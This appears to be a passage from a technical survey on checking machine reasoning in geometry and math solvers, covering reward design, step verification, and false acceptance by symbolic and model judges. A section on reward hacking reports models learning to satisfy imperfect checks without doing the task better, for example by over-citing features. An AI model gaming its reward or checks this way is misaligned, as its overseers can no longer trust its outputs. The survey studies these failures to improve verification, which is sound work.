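Another problem asks for the shaded area between a circle of radius 21 and a regular pentagon. The description had the pentagon inside the circle, and the solver got stuck. The adviser moved the circle inside the pentagon and supplied a formula for the pentagon's area:

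5 × 21² × tan(π/5)

Subtracting the circle's area gives the correct answer, 216.6. This repair changed a fact and added a formula the solver had not derived.

After at most three rounds, the system falls back on the adviser's direct answer, without a proof from the solver. This fallback was used on 105 problems from Geometry3K and PGPS9K and was correct on 33.3% of them.

The researchers also tested the system without the adviser and with only one of its functions:

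| Version | Geometry3K | PGPS9K |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 73.3% | 72.1% |
| Corrections only | 80.4% | 75.6% |
| Hypotheses only | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Both | 90.5% | 90.1% |

On Geometry3K, corrections alone added 7.1 points and hypotheses alone added 4.3, but together they added 17.2. One likely reason is that many problems need both. The solver may still get stuck after a correction removes a conflict, and a hypothesis helps little while the description contains a conflict.

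The gains on the two test sets amount to about 283 more right answers. This matches the successes the paper reports, which are 171 after one round, 77 after two and 35 at the limit of three. The figure of 35 equals a third of the 105 fallback problems, so about one in eight of the added answers probably came from the fallback and had no symbolic proof.

GPT-5.2, a strong general model at the time of the tests, scored 77.9% on Geometry3K without a solver. It scored higher than BiNSGPS without its adviser but well below the full system. The comparison does not show how a newer model would score alone, or how much BiNSGPS would improve with a newer model as its adviser.

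Human raters also examined the steps in solutions to 100 Geometry3K questions. They judged every step valid in 96% of BiNSGPS's solutions, compared with 78% for Qwen3-VL-Plus, which BiNSGPS uses as its adviser, and 70% for GPT-4o. They did not rate GPT-5.2.

A wrong repair can go undetected, as in one of BiNSGPS's failures. The task was to find w in a parallelogram with four labelled lengths, 4w − 7, 2w + 3, 3b + 1 and 2b + 5. The adviser attached some of the lengths to the wrong segments, but the solver still found the right answer, w = 5. All four lengths equal 13 when w = 5 and b = 4, so no pairing of them could produce a conflict.

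### Proof and consistency

The two systems differ mainly in what they require of a new statement. SD-GPS requires a proof of each lemma, while BiNSGPS keeps a hypothesis unless the solver finds a conflict with it.

Suppose the solver is stuck on the chord problem after finding that CD = 4. The adviser could wrongly propose that BC = 3, which would make the chord 7 units long. To refute this, the solver needs the line AB or the theorem about bisected chords, and if it had either, it would probably not be stuck. A test for conflict is therefore weakest when the system uses hypotheses.

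The same applies to the pentagon formula. If the adviser had written 6 instead of 5, the shaded area would be about 537. The solver could detect the mistake only if it had another way to find the pentagon's area.

SD-GPS avoids this risk for lemmas, but not for descriptions. Neither system can prove that a repaired description matches the diagram. BiNSGPS aligned diagram and text accurately in 80% of 100 sampled problems, compared with 56% to 60% for general multimodal models working alone.

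BiNSGPS's more permissive test lets it use knowledge that its solver lacks, which probably contributes to its higher accuracy. But the systems also differ in their models and in how they interpret the diagram, so the difference in their scores does not measure how much requiring proof lowers accuracy.

### Feedback to the instructions

A system can also use failures to improve the instructions for writing descriptions. *GeoReform* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that more formal detail can do harm. Adding a formal description to the input of an eight-billion-parameter model corrected 28 wrong answers out of 200 problems but made 13 right answers wrong. Some descriptions included true but irrelevant angle relations that led the model away from a simple solution. Others did not make clear which angle a label referred to.

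GeoReform runs the model on a small batch of training problems and collects the failures. Another model compares each description with the reasoning that followed and rewrites the instructions. The system keeps the new instructions only if they lead to more correct answers on the same batch, then tests them on other problems. The model's weights do not change. Completion accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 74.5% with the initial instructions to 80.0% for a 32-billion-parameter model, and from 37.0% to 53.5% for a 2-billion-parameter model.

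This method needs problems with known answers, and no symbolic solver checks the reasoning. Revising the instructions can therefore favour descriptions that help the model reach the answer without making its steps more reliable.

*Geometry3K and PGPS9K* now have these results for completion accuracy. The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B is from *Reactivating Test-Time Scaling for Plane Geometry Problem Solving* (2026):

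| System | Geometry3K | PGPS9K |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.2, without a solver | 77.9% | 72.5% |
| GeoReform with Qwen3VL-32B | 80.0% | |
| Kimi-K2.5, without a solver | 82.9% | 73.0% |
| SD-GPS | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| BiNSGPS with Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| BiNSGPS with Qwen3-VL-Plus | 90.5% | 90.1% |

Part of BiNSGPS's lead comes from a fallback that answers when its solver fails, which adds about two percentage points on average across both test sets. SD-GPS leaves such problems unsolved and gets no credit for doing so under completion accuracy.

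### Rewards with several layers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs for the same problem and a program scores them. Training then makes outputs that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. If only a right answer earns a reward, the model learns nothing from a group in which every output is wrong. A layered reward can still score an output that nearly worked above one that no program could read.

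SD-GPS's reward for a description D has three terms:

R(D) = λ₁ × format(D) + λ₂ × execution(D) + λ₃ × answer(D)

Each term is 1 or 0. The format term is 1 if the parser accepts the description, the execution term if the solver can build a consistent set of facts from it, and the answer term if the solver's answer matches the known one. If parsing fails, the later terms are 0. The constants λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ weight the terms.

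With illustrative weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, four descriptions of the chord problem would receive these rewards. The last column is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation:

| Description | Reward | Relative to the group |
|---|---|---|
| A length has no value, so parsing fails | 0 | −0.96 |
| It adds the false fact EA = 4, which causes a contradiction | 0.1 | −0.71 |
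| It swaps the lengths of CA and EC, giving a chord of 9.17 | 0.4 | +0.06 |
| It is correct | 1.0 | +1.60 |

Training would make the swapped description slightly more probable, even though it is wrong. If the group did not include the correct description, the swapped one would score 1.37 standard deviations above the average. Partial rewards of this kind help a model that rarely produces valid output, but on hard problems they can reinforce consistent mistakes. Li and colleagues report a gain of 4.6 points from the whole reward but do not report testing its terms separately.

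Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *SQL-R1*, use a similar reward for database queries. The format term is 1 or −1, the execution term 2 or −2, and the result term 3 or −3. After a failure, the model receives 0 for the terms that follow. Apart from a bonus for length, the totals are:

- −1 for a badly formatted output;
- −1 for a well-formatted query that does not run;
- 0 for a query that runs but returns the wrong result;
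- 6 for a query that returns the right result.

The reward is therefore the same for bad formatting as for a query that fails to run. A query that runs but is wrong scores only one-seventh of the way from the lowest total to the highest. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) uses a similar proportion, giving such a query an execution reward of 0.2 and a correct one 1.0. *Beyond Static Pipelines* (2026) also skips the later checks when a query fails to run.

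With a model of seven billion parameters, Ma and colleagues' training raised accuracy on the BIRD database questions from 58.2% to 63.1%. They then removed one term at a time:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All terms | 63.1% |
| Without the format term | 60.4% |
| Without the execution term | 60.7% |
| Without the length term | 61.0% |
| Without the result term | 62.4% |

Removing the reward for right results made the least difference, but the model could still receive up to 1.5 points for correctness because the length bonus also applies only when the result is right. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model can learn almost as much when it is rewarded only for form and execution.

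### Rewarding each step

A single reward for a whole solution gives correct and incorrect steps the same credit. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, instead reward each step of a logical argument. In their system, PROOF-R1, a step lists the facts it depends on, its conclusion and the rule it applies. Programs then assign one of four rewards:

| Result of the checks | Reward |
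|---|---|
| The step is badly formed | 0 |
| The conclusion does not follow from the listed facts | 0.1 |
| The conclusion follows, but the step does not match its named rule or makes no progress | 0.3 |
| The step passes every check | 1.0 |

The second check uses Z3 to test entailment, as VeriCoT does. Suppose every manager and every engineer has access to a building, and Alex is an engineer but not a manager. A step earns 0.1 if it concludes from the rule about managers that Alex lacks access, but it can earn 1.0 if it concludes from the rule about engineers that Alex has access. Later steps can depend only on conclusions that have passed, so a false conclusion cannot support the rest of the argument.

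The check for progress rejects repeated conclusions, restated premises and statements that are always true. Without it, a model could earn full rewards by repeating its premises or earlier conclusions. Training subtracts a running average for the relevant rule from each reward and keeps that average at 0.3 or above, so the verification reward never makes an empty step more probable.

PROOF-R1 also traces the final answer back through the listed facts. Only the steps on this path receive credit or blame for the answer, so a valid but irrelevant step gets no credit when the answer is right.

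The researchers compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on ProverQA, a set of logic problems. The reward for whole solutions is 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but at least one step fails, and 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is valid.

| Training | Right answers | Steps that follow logically | Steps that match their named rule |
|---|---|---|---|
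| Worked examples only | 47.0% | 66.4% | 19.9% |
| Reward for format and answer | 47.3% | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| Reward for whole solutions | 59.6% | 62.6% | 15.2% |
| PROOF-R1 | 62.8% | 70.2% | 41.2% |

Before this training, 67.6% of the model's steps followed logically and 18.9% matched their named rule. PROOF-R1 improved the naming and use of rules much more than basic validity. These rates come from the same kinds of checks as the reward, so some increase is expected from training on them. The increase in correct answers is stronger evidence that the reasoning improved.

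Results on other problems were similar. After training on ProverQA, a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 80.9% to 94.9% on ProofWriter. On 51 problems from FOLIO, a human-written collection, it improved only from 88.9% to 90.9%, but the share of its steps that followed logically rose from 64.5% to 82.6%.

The researchers also repeated the checks on Qwen2.5-7B's solutions with two other solvers and the proof assistant Isabelle, and the pass rates did not change, so a fault in Z3 is unlikely to explain the gains. If every step behind an answer passes the entailment check and the formulas express the problem correctly, the premises prove the answer. ProverQA supplies its premises as formulas, which avoids most of the translation errors that affect reasoning in ordinary language.

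### When the reward rises and correctness falls

A model can also learn to satisfy a check without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is usually hard to measure because no one can compute the true quality of every output. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute it.

In this task, a set of rules allows or blocks an action on the basis of ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A model with four billion parameters explains the decision by citing the features responsible. The true score is highest when it cites all the features that matter and no others. The researchers trained the model on this score and on several imperfect substitutes:

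| Reward used in training | Final score on that reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | | 0.731 |
| The true score | | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the explanation includes the relevant features | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the explanation states the right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The rewards for citing enough features and for including the relevant ones don't penalize extra features, so the model learned to cite too many with either one. In one explanation it cited eight features when three determined the decision. The reward for stating the right decision had little effect because almost every output already stated it correctly. All the outputs in a group therefore usually received the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

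Training still worked with two imperfect checks, a language model judge and a check that could not distinguish some related features, because both usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. The reward for sufficient features caused harm in all ten replication runs. The size of the harm varied, exceeding two standard errors in seven of them.

PROOF-R1's entailment check has a similar weakness, since adding unnecessary facts to a step's list can't make a valid conclusion invalid. The added facts could also put irrelevant steps on the path to the answer and earn them credit. The prompt limits each step to fewer than five facts, which reduces how many unnecessary ones can be added.

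A reward can also fail to correct an error without encouraging it. Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, define a reward's sensitivity to an error as

|average reward with the error − average reward without it|

They prove that if the sensitivity is zero, training gives no systematic signal against the error. For example, a query that counts female students may include an unnecessary table of courses and still return the right number. A reward based only on the result scores this query the same as a simpler one. In their simulations, which did not involve a language model, unnecessary tables that never changed the result remained in 20% of queries after 2,000 training steps. Errors in the conditions, which usually did change the result, fell from 30% to 0.4%.

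A reward for the answer would also give full credit to the program that finds the chord by adding 3 and 5. The same method usually gives a wrong length on other circles, so training on varied problems would discourage it. But a missing justification that never changes the answer would not affect the reward.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also found that a language model's verifier reward could rise while its correctness fell. A correction based on audits of the verifier reversed the trend.

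Arunkumar and colleagues identified risky rewards before training. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each reward scored the worse of two higher. The error rate was 50.4%, no better than chance, for the reward based on the decision alone, and 20.8% for the one based on sufficient features. Together with the direction of the errors and a short trial run, these rates predicted how training would fail. A developer could test a geometry reward the same way on pairs of programs, such as the correct chord program and the one that uses EC in place of CA.

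## What the layers catch and what passes them all

Zhang and colleagues added the three checks to PGPSNet-v2 one at a time and measured completion accuracy on the 1,000 test problems of PGPS9K. Each problem is worth 0.1 points, so the gains convert directly into numbers of problems:

| Checks in use | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 63.9% | 67.1% |
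| Form | 60.8% (+11 problems) | 64.6% (+7) | 67.5% (+4) |
| Form and executability | 62.4% (+16) | 66.0% (+14) | 68.7% (+12) |
| Form, executability and semantic | 63.4% (+10) | 66.9% (+9) | 69.4% (+7) |

The full verifier adds 37 correct answers for the small network, 30 for the medium one and 23 for the large one. The executability check contributes most at every size. The form check loses the most value as the network grows, probably because larger networks rarely leave out an operand.

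Zhang and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to larger networks performing better without a verifier. That accounts for about half of the decline. The small network got 403 problems wrong, and the verifier corrected a net 9.2% of them. At that rate, a net 30 of the large network's 329 errors would have been corrected, but the actual number was 23. The larger network's mistakes may be harder to detect, but a difference of seven problems could also be due to chance.

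The paper gives no error bars, and some of the differences involve very few problems. Each gain is a net figure, because a check can also remove a right program and promote a wrong one. The form check's gain for the large network is four problems. Even if the check corrected four answers and spoiled none, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The total gain of 23 is much less likely to be due to chance. The decline from 37 to 23 is less certain, although it appears in all three checks.

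These figures also understate how many errors the checks catch, because accuracy stays the same when the verifier rejects a wrong program and the next one to pass is also wrong.

The verifier helps less when the solver can choose from four possible answers. For the small network, its gain falls from 3.7 to 2.2 points on PGPS9K and from 2.4 to 1.2 points on Geometry3K. The options already reveal some of the errors the verifier would catch, since an answer that matches none of them must be wrong. When that happens, the scoring method picks an option at random, which is right a quarter of the time.

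### What the checks caught in two problems

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the verifier with two problems. In the secant problem described earlier, the verifier rejected the candidate because of a negative value, which came from a wrong length in the previous step. If the wrong length had produced a positive value, the candidate would have passed that rule.

The other problem asks for the area of a parallelogram, and the solver first has to find its height from a hypotenuse and an angle. One candidate fails the form check because its third step doesn't fit the area formula, which takes a base, a height and an area. Another passes the form check and runs, but its second step breaks the paper's semantic rules for the cosine, which require V1 to be a particular side relative to the angle N2.

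This is the paper's best evidence that the software checks what a number measures as well as its size. It is not conclusive, because a misplaced side can also break a rule about values, for example by making a leg longer than the hypotenuse.

The paper's value rules for the Pythagorean theorem are 0 < a < c, 0 < b < c and a + b > c. Any three positive numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c² also satisfy these rules, so once the executor has solved the equation, the rules can reject only values that are negative, zero or not real. They therefore can't reject "Gougu N1 V1 V0", which uses EC in place of CA.

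The same weakness may explain one of PGPSNet-v2's wrong answers. In a problem about an isosceles triangle, the solver confused the base angles, the apex angle and a vertically opposite angle. Checking the numbers alone often can't catch such a mistake. If one angle is 40°, for example, the triangle is possible whether that angle is the apex, which makes the base angles 70°, or a base angle, which makes the apex 100°.

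### Valid steps that lead to a wrong answer

Suppose the semantic check had complete role rules and always rejected EC as a side of triangle ACD. These programs for the chord problem could still pass:

| Program | Result | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sum N0 N1 V0, Multiple V0 C2 V1, Get V1 | 10 | It finds the diameter and never uses the right triangle |
| Sum N0 N1 V0, Gougu N0 V1 V0, Get V1 | 4 | It stops at half the chord |
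| The correct program, with CA misread as 8 | 12 | It fits the recorded figure but not the real one |
| Sum N0 N1 V0, Sum N0 V0 V1, Get V1 | 8 | The number is right, but the steps don't justify it as the chord |

The program that returns 10 applies a valid rule that doesn't help reach the goal. The radius is 5 and the diameter is twice the radius, but BD is not a diameter.

The program that returns 4 computes its sum correctly, uses the correct right triangle, and correctly finds that CD is 4 units long, but the problem asks for BD. The published algorithm can't detect this error because it takes only the candidate solutions, the executor and the theorem knowledge base as inputs, without the question.

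This kind of mistake is easy to make in PGPS9K, where problems often share a diagram. For example, the same triangle RST with centroid Z appears in three problems, where the unknowns are SZ, SR and ZV. A correct program for any one of them would pass every check on the other two.

A goal check would compare the final quantity with the one in the question. For PGPSNet, the check would need a record of which segment each variable measures. Barkallah and colleagues added a similar check to their proof verifier for research-level problems. Before judging the individual modules, a language model compares the proof's target theorem with the assigned problem.

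Models often answer the wrong question on hard problems. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 olympiad combinatorics problems. In 20.0% of the solutions that did not get full marks, the main fault was a wrong target, such as proving or optimising the wrong statement. The grader had already marked these solutions down, so the figure measures how often models make this mistake, not how often a verifier misses it.

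The effect of misread diagrams is easier to estimate. Most of Zhang and colleagues' results for PGPSNet-v2 use human-annotated descriptions of the diagrams. When a separate network read the diagrams instead, the small version's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.3% on PGPS9K, and from 68.2% to 65.2% on Geometry3K. The drop on PGPS9K amounts to 31 fewer right answers, almost as many as the 37 that the verifier adds. The verifier was running in both cases, so it did not make up for the misreadings.

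Other false acceptances come from missing conditions in the knowledge base and, for prose, from unfaithful translations.

### Right answers from wrong steps

The program that reaches 8 by adding 3 and 5 has many counterparts in prose. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts them into four kinds:

- An error has no effect on the answer. For example, the solver finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for |x|.
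- The solver makes an unproved assumption that happens to hold.
- An unsound method gives the right number by coincidence.
- The right value appears after some confused steps, with no derivation. The paper calls this a "miracle step".

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports similar faults, found by reading solutions manually. In one solution, the model assumed a function's values at three points without explanation and still reached the right answer.

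PGPSNet's language prevents some of these faults, such as false sums, because the executor does the arithmetic. It doesn't prevent coincidences, and it may even allow miracle steps. The language includes the constant C8, and the printed entry for "Get" doesn't exclude constants, so the one-line program "Get C8" could return 8 for the chord problem.

Right answers from wrong steps are probably rare for PGPSNet-v2. On Geometry3K, the large version answered 72.8% of problems correctly and wrote the reference program for 70.8%. The difference, about 12 problems, is the share it answered correctly with a different program, and many of those programs are presumably valid alternatives. If the reference programs are sound, at most 2% of problems got a right answer from wrong steps, while 27.2% got a wrong answer.

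Such a case is a false acceptance if the verifier is meant to ensure valid reasoning, but not if it only has to ensure a right answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that the designer has to choose between these goals.

### When a language model is the judge

A language model that judges solutions can make a different kind of mistake by accepting a wrong solution that sounds convincing. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured this in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, using a system designed to save money. A small model answers each question, a second model judges the answer, and a stronger model replaces any answer the judge rejects.

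Rajput and colleagues used one judge, GPT-4o mini, to check answers to school word problems from GSM8K. The solvers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest solver (95% interval 8% to 17%) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter solver (44% to 66%), an increase well beyond chance. The rates for the three largest solvers are too close to rank. The researchers conclude that stronger solvers make subtler mistakes, which are harder for the same judge to catch.

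A stronger judge accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. On hard competition questions, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter solver's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, and 39% were wrong. These figures imply that it also rejected about 15% of the right answers.

In a separate experiment, the researchers repeatedly trained the 7-billion-parameter solver on corrections to the answers that GPT-4o mini had rejected. The solver got worse, although they had expected it to improve. The share of wrong answers that reached the user varied between 14% and 32% over the rounds, while the system's estimate stayed near 3%. The system based its estimate on the same judge that had accepted the answers, so it could not detect the errors the judge had missed.

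Each training run used a single random seed, so another run might go differently. The gap between 3% and 14% or more is probably too large to come from the choice of seed. The comparison of solver sizes involved no training, so it doesn't have this weakness.

PGPSNet-v2 would have a more extreme version of the same problem. Rerunning its theorem verifier on the programs the verifier had already accepted would give an estimated error rate of exactly zero, but the small version's answers are wrong on 36.6% of the test problems.

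Unlike a model judge, a fixed symbolic check is unaffected by persuasive wording, and its designers can list what it tests. "Get V1" passes PGPSNet-v2 because none of its checks uses the question, and adding one that does would fix this for every problem. A model judge's blind spots are harder to describe and may change with the prompt.

A fixed check can still accept a larger share of a stronger solver's mistakes. Iyengar's results for HumanEval, described earlier, show this for ordinary software tests. The corresponding rates for PGPSNet-v2 are unknown.

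### What learned step-checkers miss

Some learned checkers judge each step of a solution instead of the whole. A common type is the process reward model, a network trained to score steps. Its score usually reflects whether a step could lead to the right answer, which is not the same as whether the step is correct.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested 29 checkers on solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked enough support or relied on an earlier mistake. The paper combines two rates into one score:

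score = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the checker's accuracy on correct material and b is its accuracy on faulty material. A checker that accepts everything scores 0, because b is 0.

The best process reward model scored 78.3 for finding the first error in a solution on an older benchmark, ProcessBench, but only 37.3 on the new problems. GPT-5, the best checker in the test, scored 69.7. The weaker checkers failed mainly by accepting nearly everything. Judging from its published scores, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones when it had to label every step.

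The errors the checkers missed were often gaps in the argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true in general. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. One of the better open checkers accepted both steps.

Reasoning at greater length raised gpt-oss-120B's score for labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6. However, taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement.

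Stronger models from 2026 still have trouble with university-level proofs. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked models to judge 888 proofs that experts had labelled:

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

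GPT-5.5 therefore accepted about 27% of the invalid proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 about 62%. The researchers had deliberately kept proofs on which an automatic judge gave inconsistent verdicts, so these rates would probably be lower on an ordinary sample. The best models of late 2026 are also newer than any in the table.

GPT-5.5 sometimes reached a correct verdict without giving a correct reason. Its success rate on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1% when it also had to identify the error and explain it properly.

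Kong and colleagues also sorted the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted by type of error. Errors of reasoning, such as unjustified leaps, circular arguments and false claims, made up 66.1%. Structural errors, such as incomplete arguments and wrong references to earlier steps, made up 22.3%. Only one of the 112 was classed as having an unsupported premise or a misapplied theorem, the kind of fault that a semantic check looks for. The paper doesn't report how many proofs of each kind the set contained, so GPT-5.5 may be good at spotting such faults or may have seen few of them.

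GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation.

Repeated runs don't remove the blind spots either. Barkallah and colleagues ran their modular checker on research papers eight times with a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and the combined results still missed roughly 40% of the known errors. In a later test on 16 research-level proofs, a single run of GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors that expert referees had identified, and several runs found 71%.

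Learned checkers also miss arithmetic errors that an executor would always catch. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on triangles of sums, in which each number is the sum of two neighbours in the row above. A triangle with eight starting numbers has 28 additions, and half of the triangles contained a single wrong digit. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 on the same kind of combined measure when it read the whole triangle at once, and 98.1 when it judged each addition separately.

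Programs can also expose faults in longer arguments. Half of the problems in *ComBench* ask for an explicit object, such as a colouring or a tiling, and a program tests whether the object meets the conditions. A model grades the written proof. GPT-5.5's average proof mark on these problems fell from 72.3% to 68.4% after Zhang, Luo and colleagues reduced the marks of highly rated proofs whose object had failed the test. Some of the failures may have been correct ideas in the wrong format. The program tests only the object, so it can't detect a bad argument when the object is correct.

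Programmed and learned checkers complement each other. A program reliably catches malformed steps, bad arithmetic and violations of any rule its designers wrote down. A learned checker can use the question to detect a missing argument that no rule covers, but it often accepts gaps in reasoning that looks plausible.

### How to measure false acceptance

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. To measure it, a researcher needs to identify the wrong solutions from a source the verifier doesn't use.

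The simplest source is a hidden answer key. Rajput and colleagues used problems with known answers, hid the answers from the judge, and counted how many of the solver's wrong answers the judge had accepted. The same count would be easy for PGPSNet-v2. Without the verifier, the small network's first choice was wrong on 403 test problems, so the researcher would only need to count how many of those 403 programs pass all three checks.

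An answer key can't detect wrong steps that lead to a right answer, so the researcher also needs experts to read a sample of the solutions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats recognising wrong answers and finding wrong steps as separate abilities that need separate tests. It also warns that if a language model provides the rewards in training, using a model from the same family for the final evaluation makes the test circular.

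Another method creates solutions that must be wrong, so no human has to judge the result. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) changes the meaning of an answer and tests whether the verifier still accepts it. The paper also rewrites answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection is an error. Four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these equivalent answers.

The method suits geometry programs well. From the correct chord program, a researcher could produce these variants:

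| Change | Answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the legs: "Gougu V1 N0 V0" | 8 | accept |
| Use EC in place of CA: "Gougu N1 V1 V0" | 9.17 | reject |
| End with "Get V1" | 4 | reject |

If a problem has a single right answer, any change to its program that alters the final answer makes the program wrong. A script could therefore generate thousands of test cases from the reference programs in PGPS9K. However, artificial mistakes may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, so Pandit and colleagues used only unedited solutions from models.

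Published rates also need care because they can have different denominators. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tests programs that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical claims. An expert reviewed 101 counterexamples that the programs had accepted and found two invalid. The paper reports this as a false-accept rate of 2.0%, but it is the share of accepted items that were invalid. The expert also confirmed that 74 of 76 rejected items were invalid. The programs therefore accepted two of the 76 invalid items in the sample (74 rejected plus two accepted), or 2.6%.

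The two rates are close here only because the sample was fairly balanced. Suppose the programs had accepted 90% of all proposed counterexamples, and the share of invalid items in each group had stayed as the expert found it. Out of 1,000 items, about 18 of the 900 accepted and 97 of the 100 rejected would be invalid. The programs would then have accepted about 15% of the invalid items, even though only 2% of the accepted items were invalid.

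A false acceptance rate measured on a small sample is very uncertain. If a verifier accepts 20 out of 100 wrong programs, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 13% to 29%.
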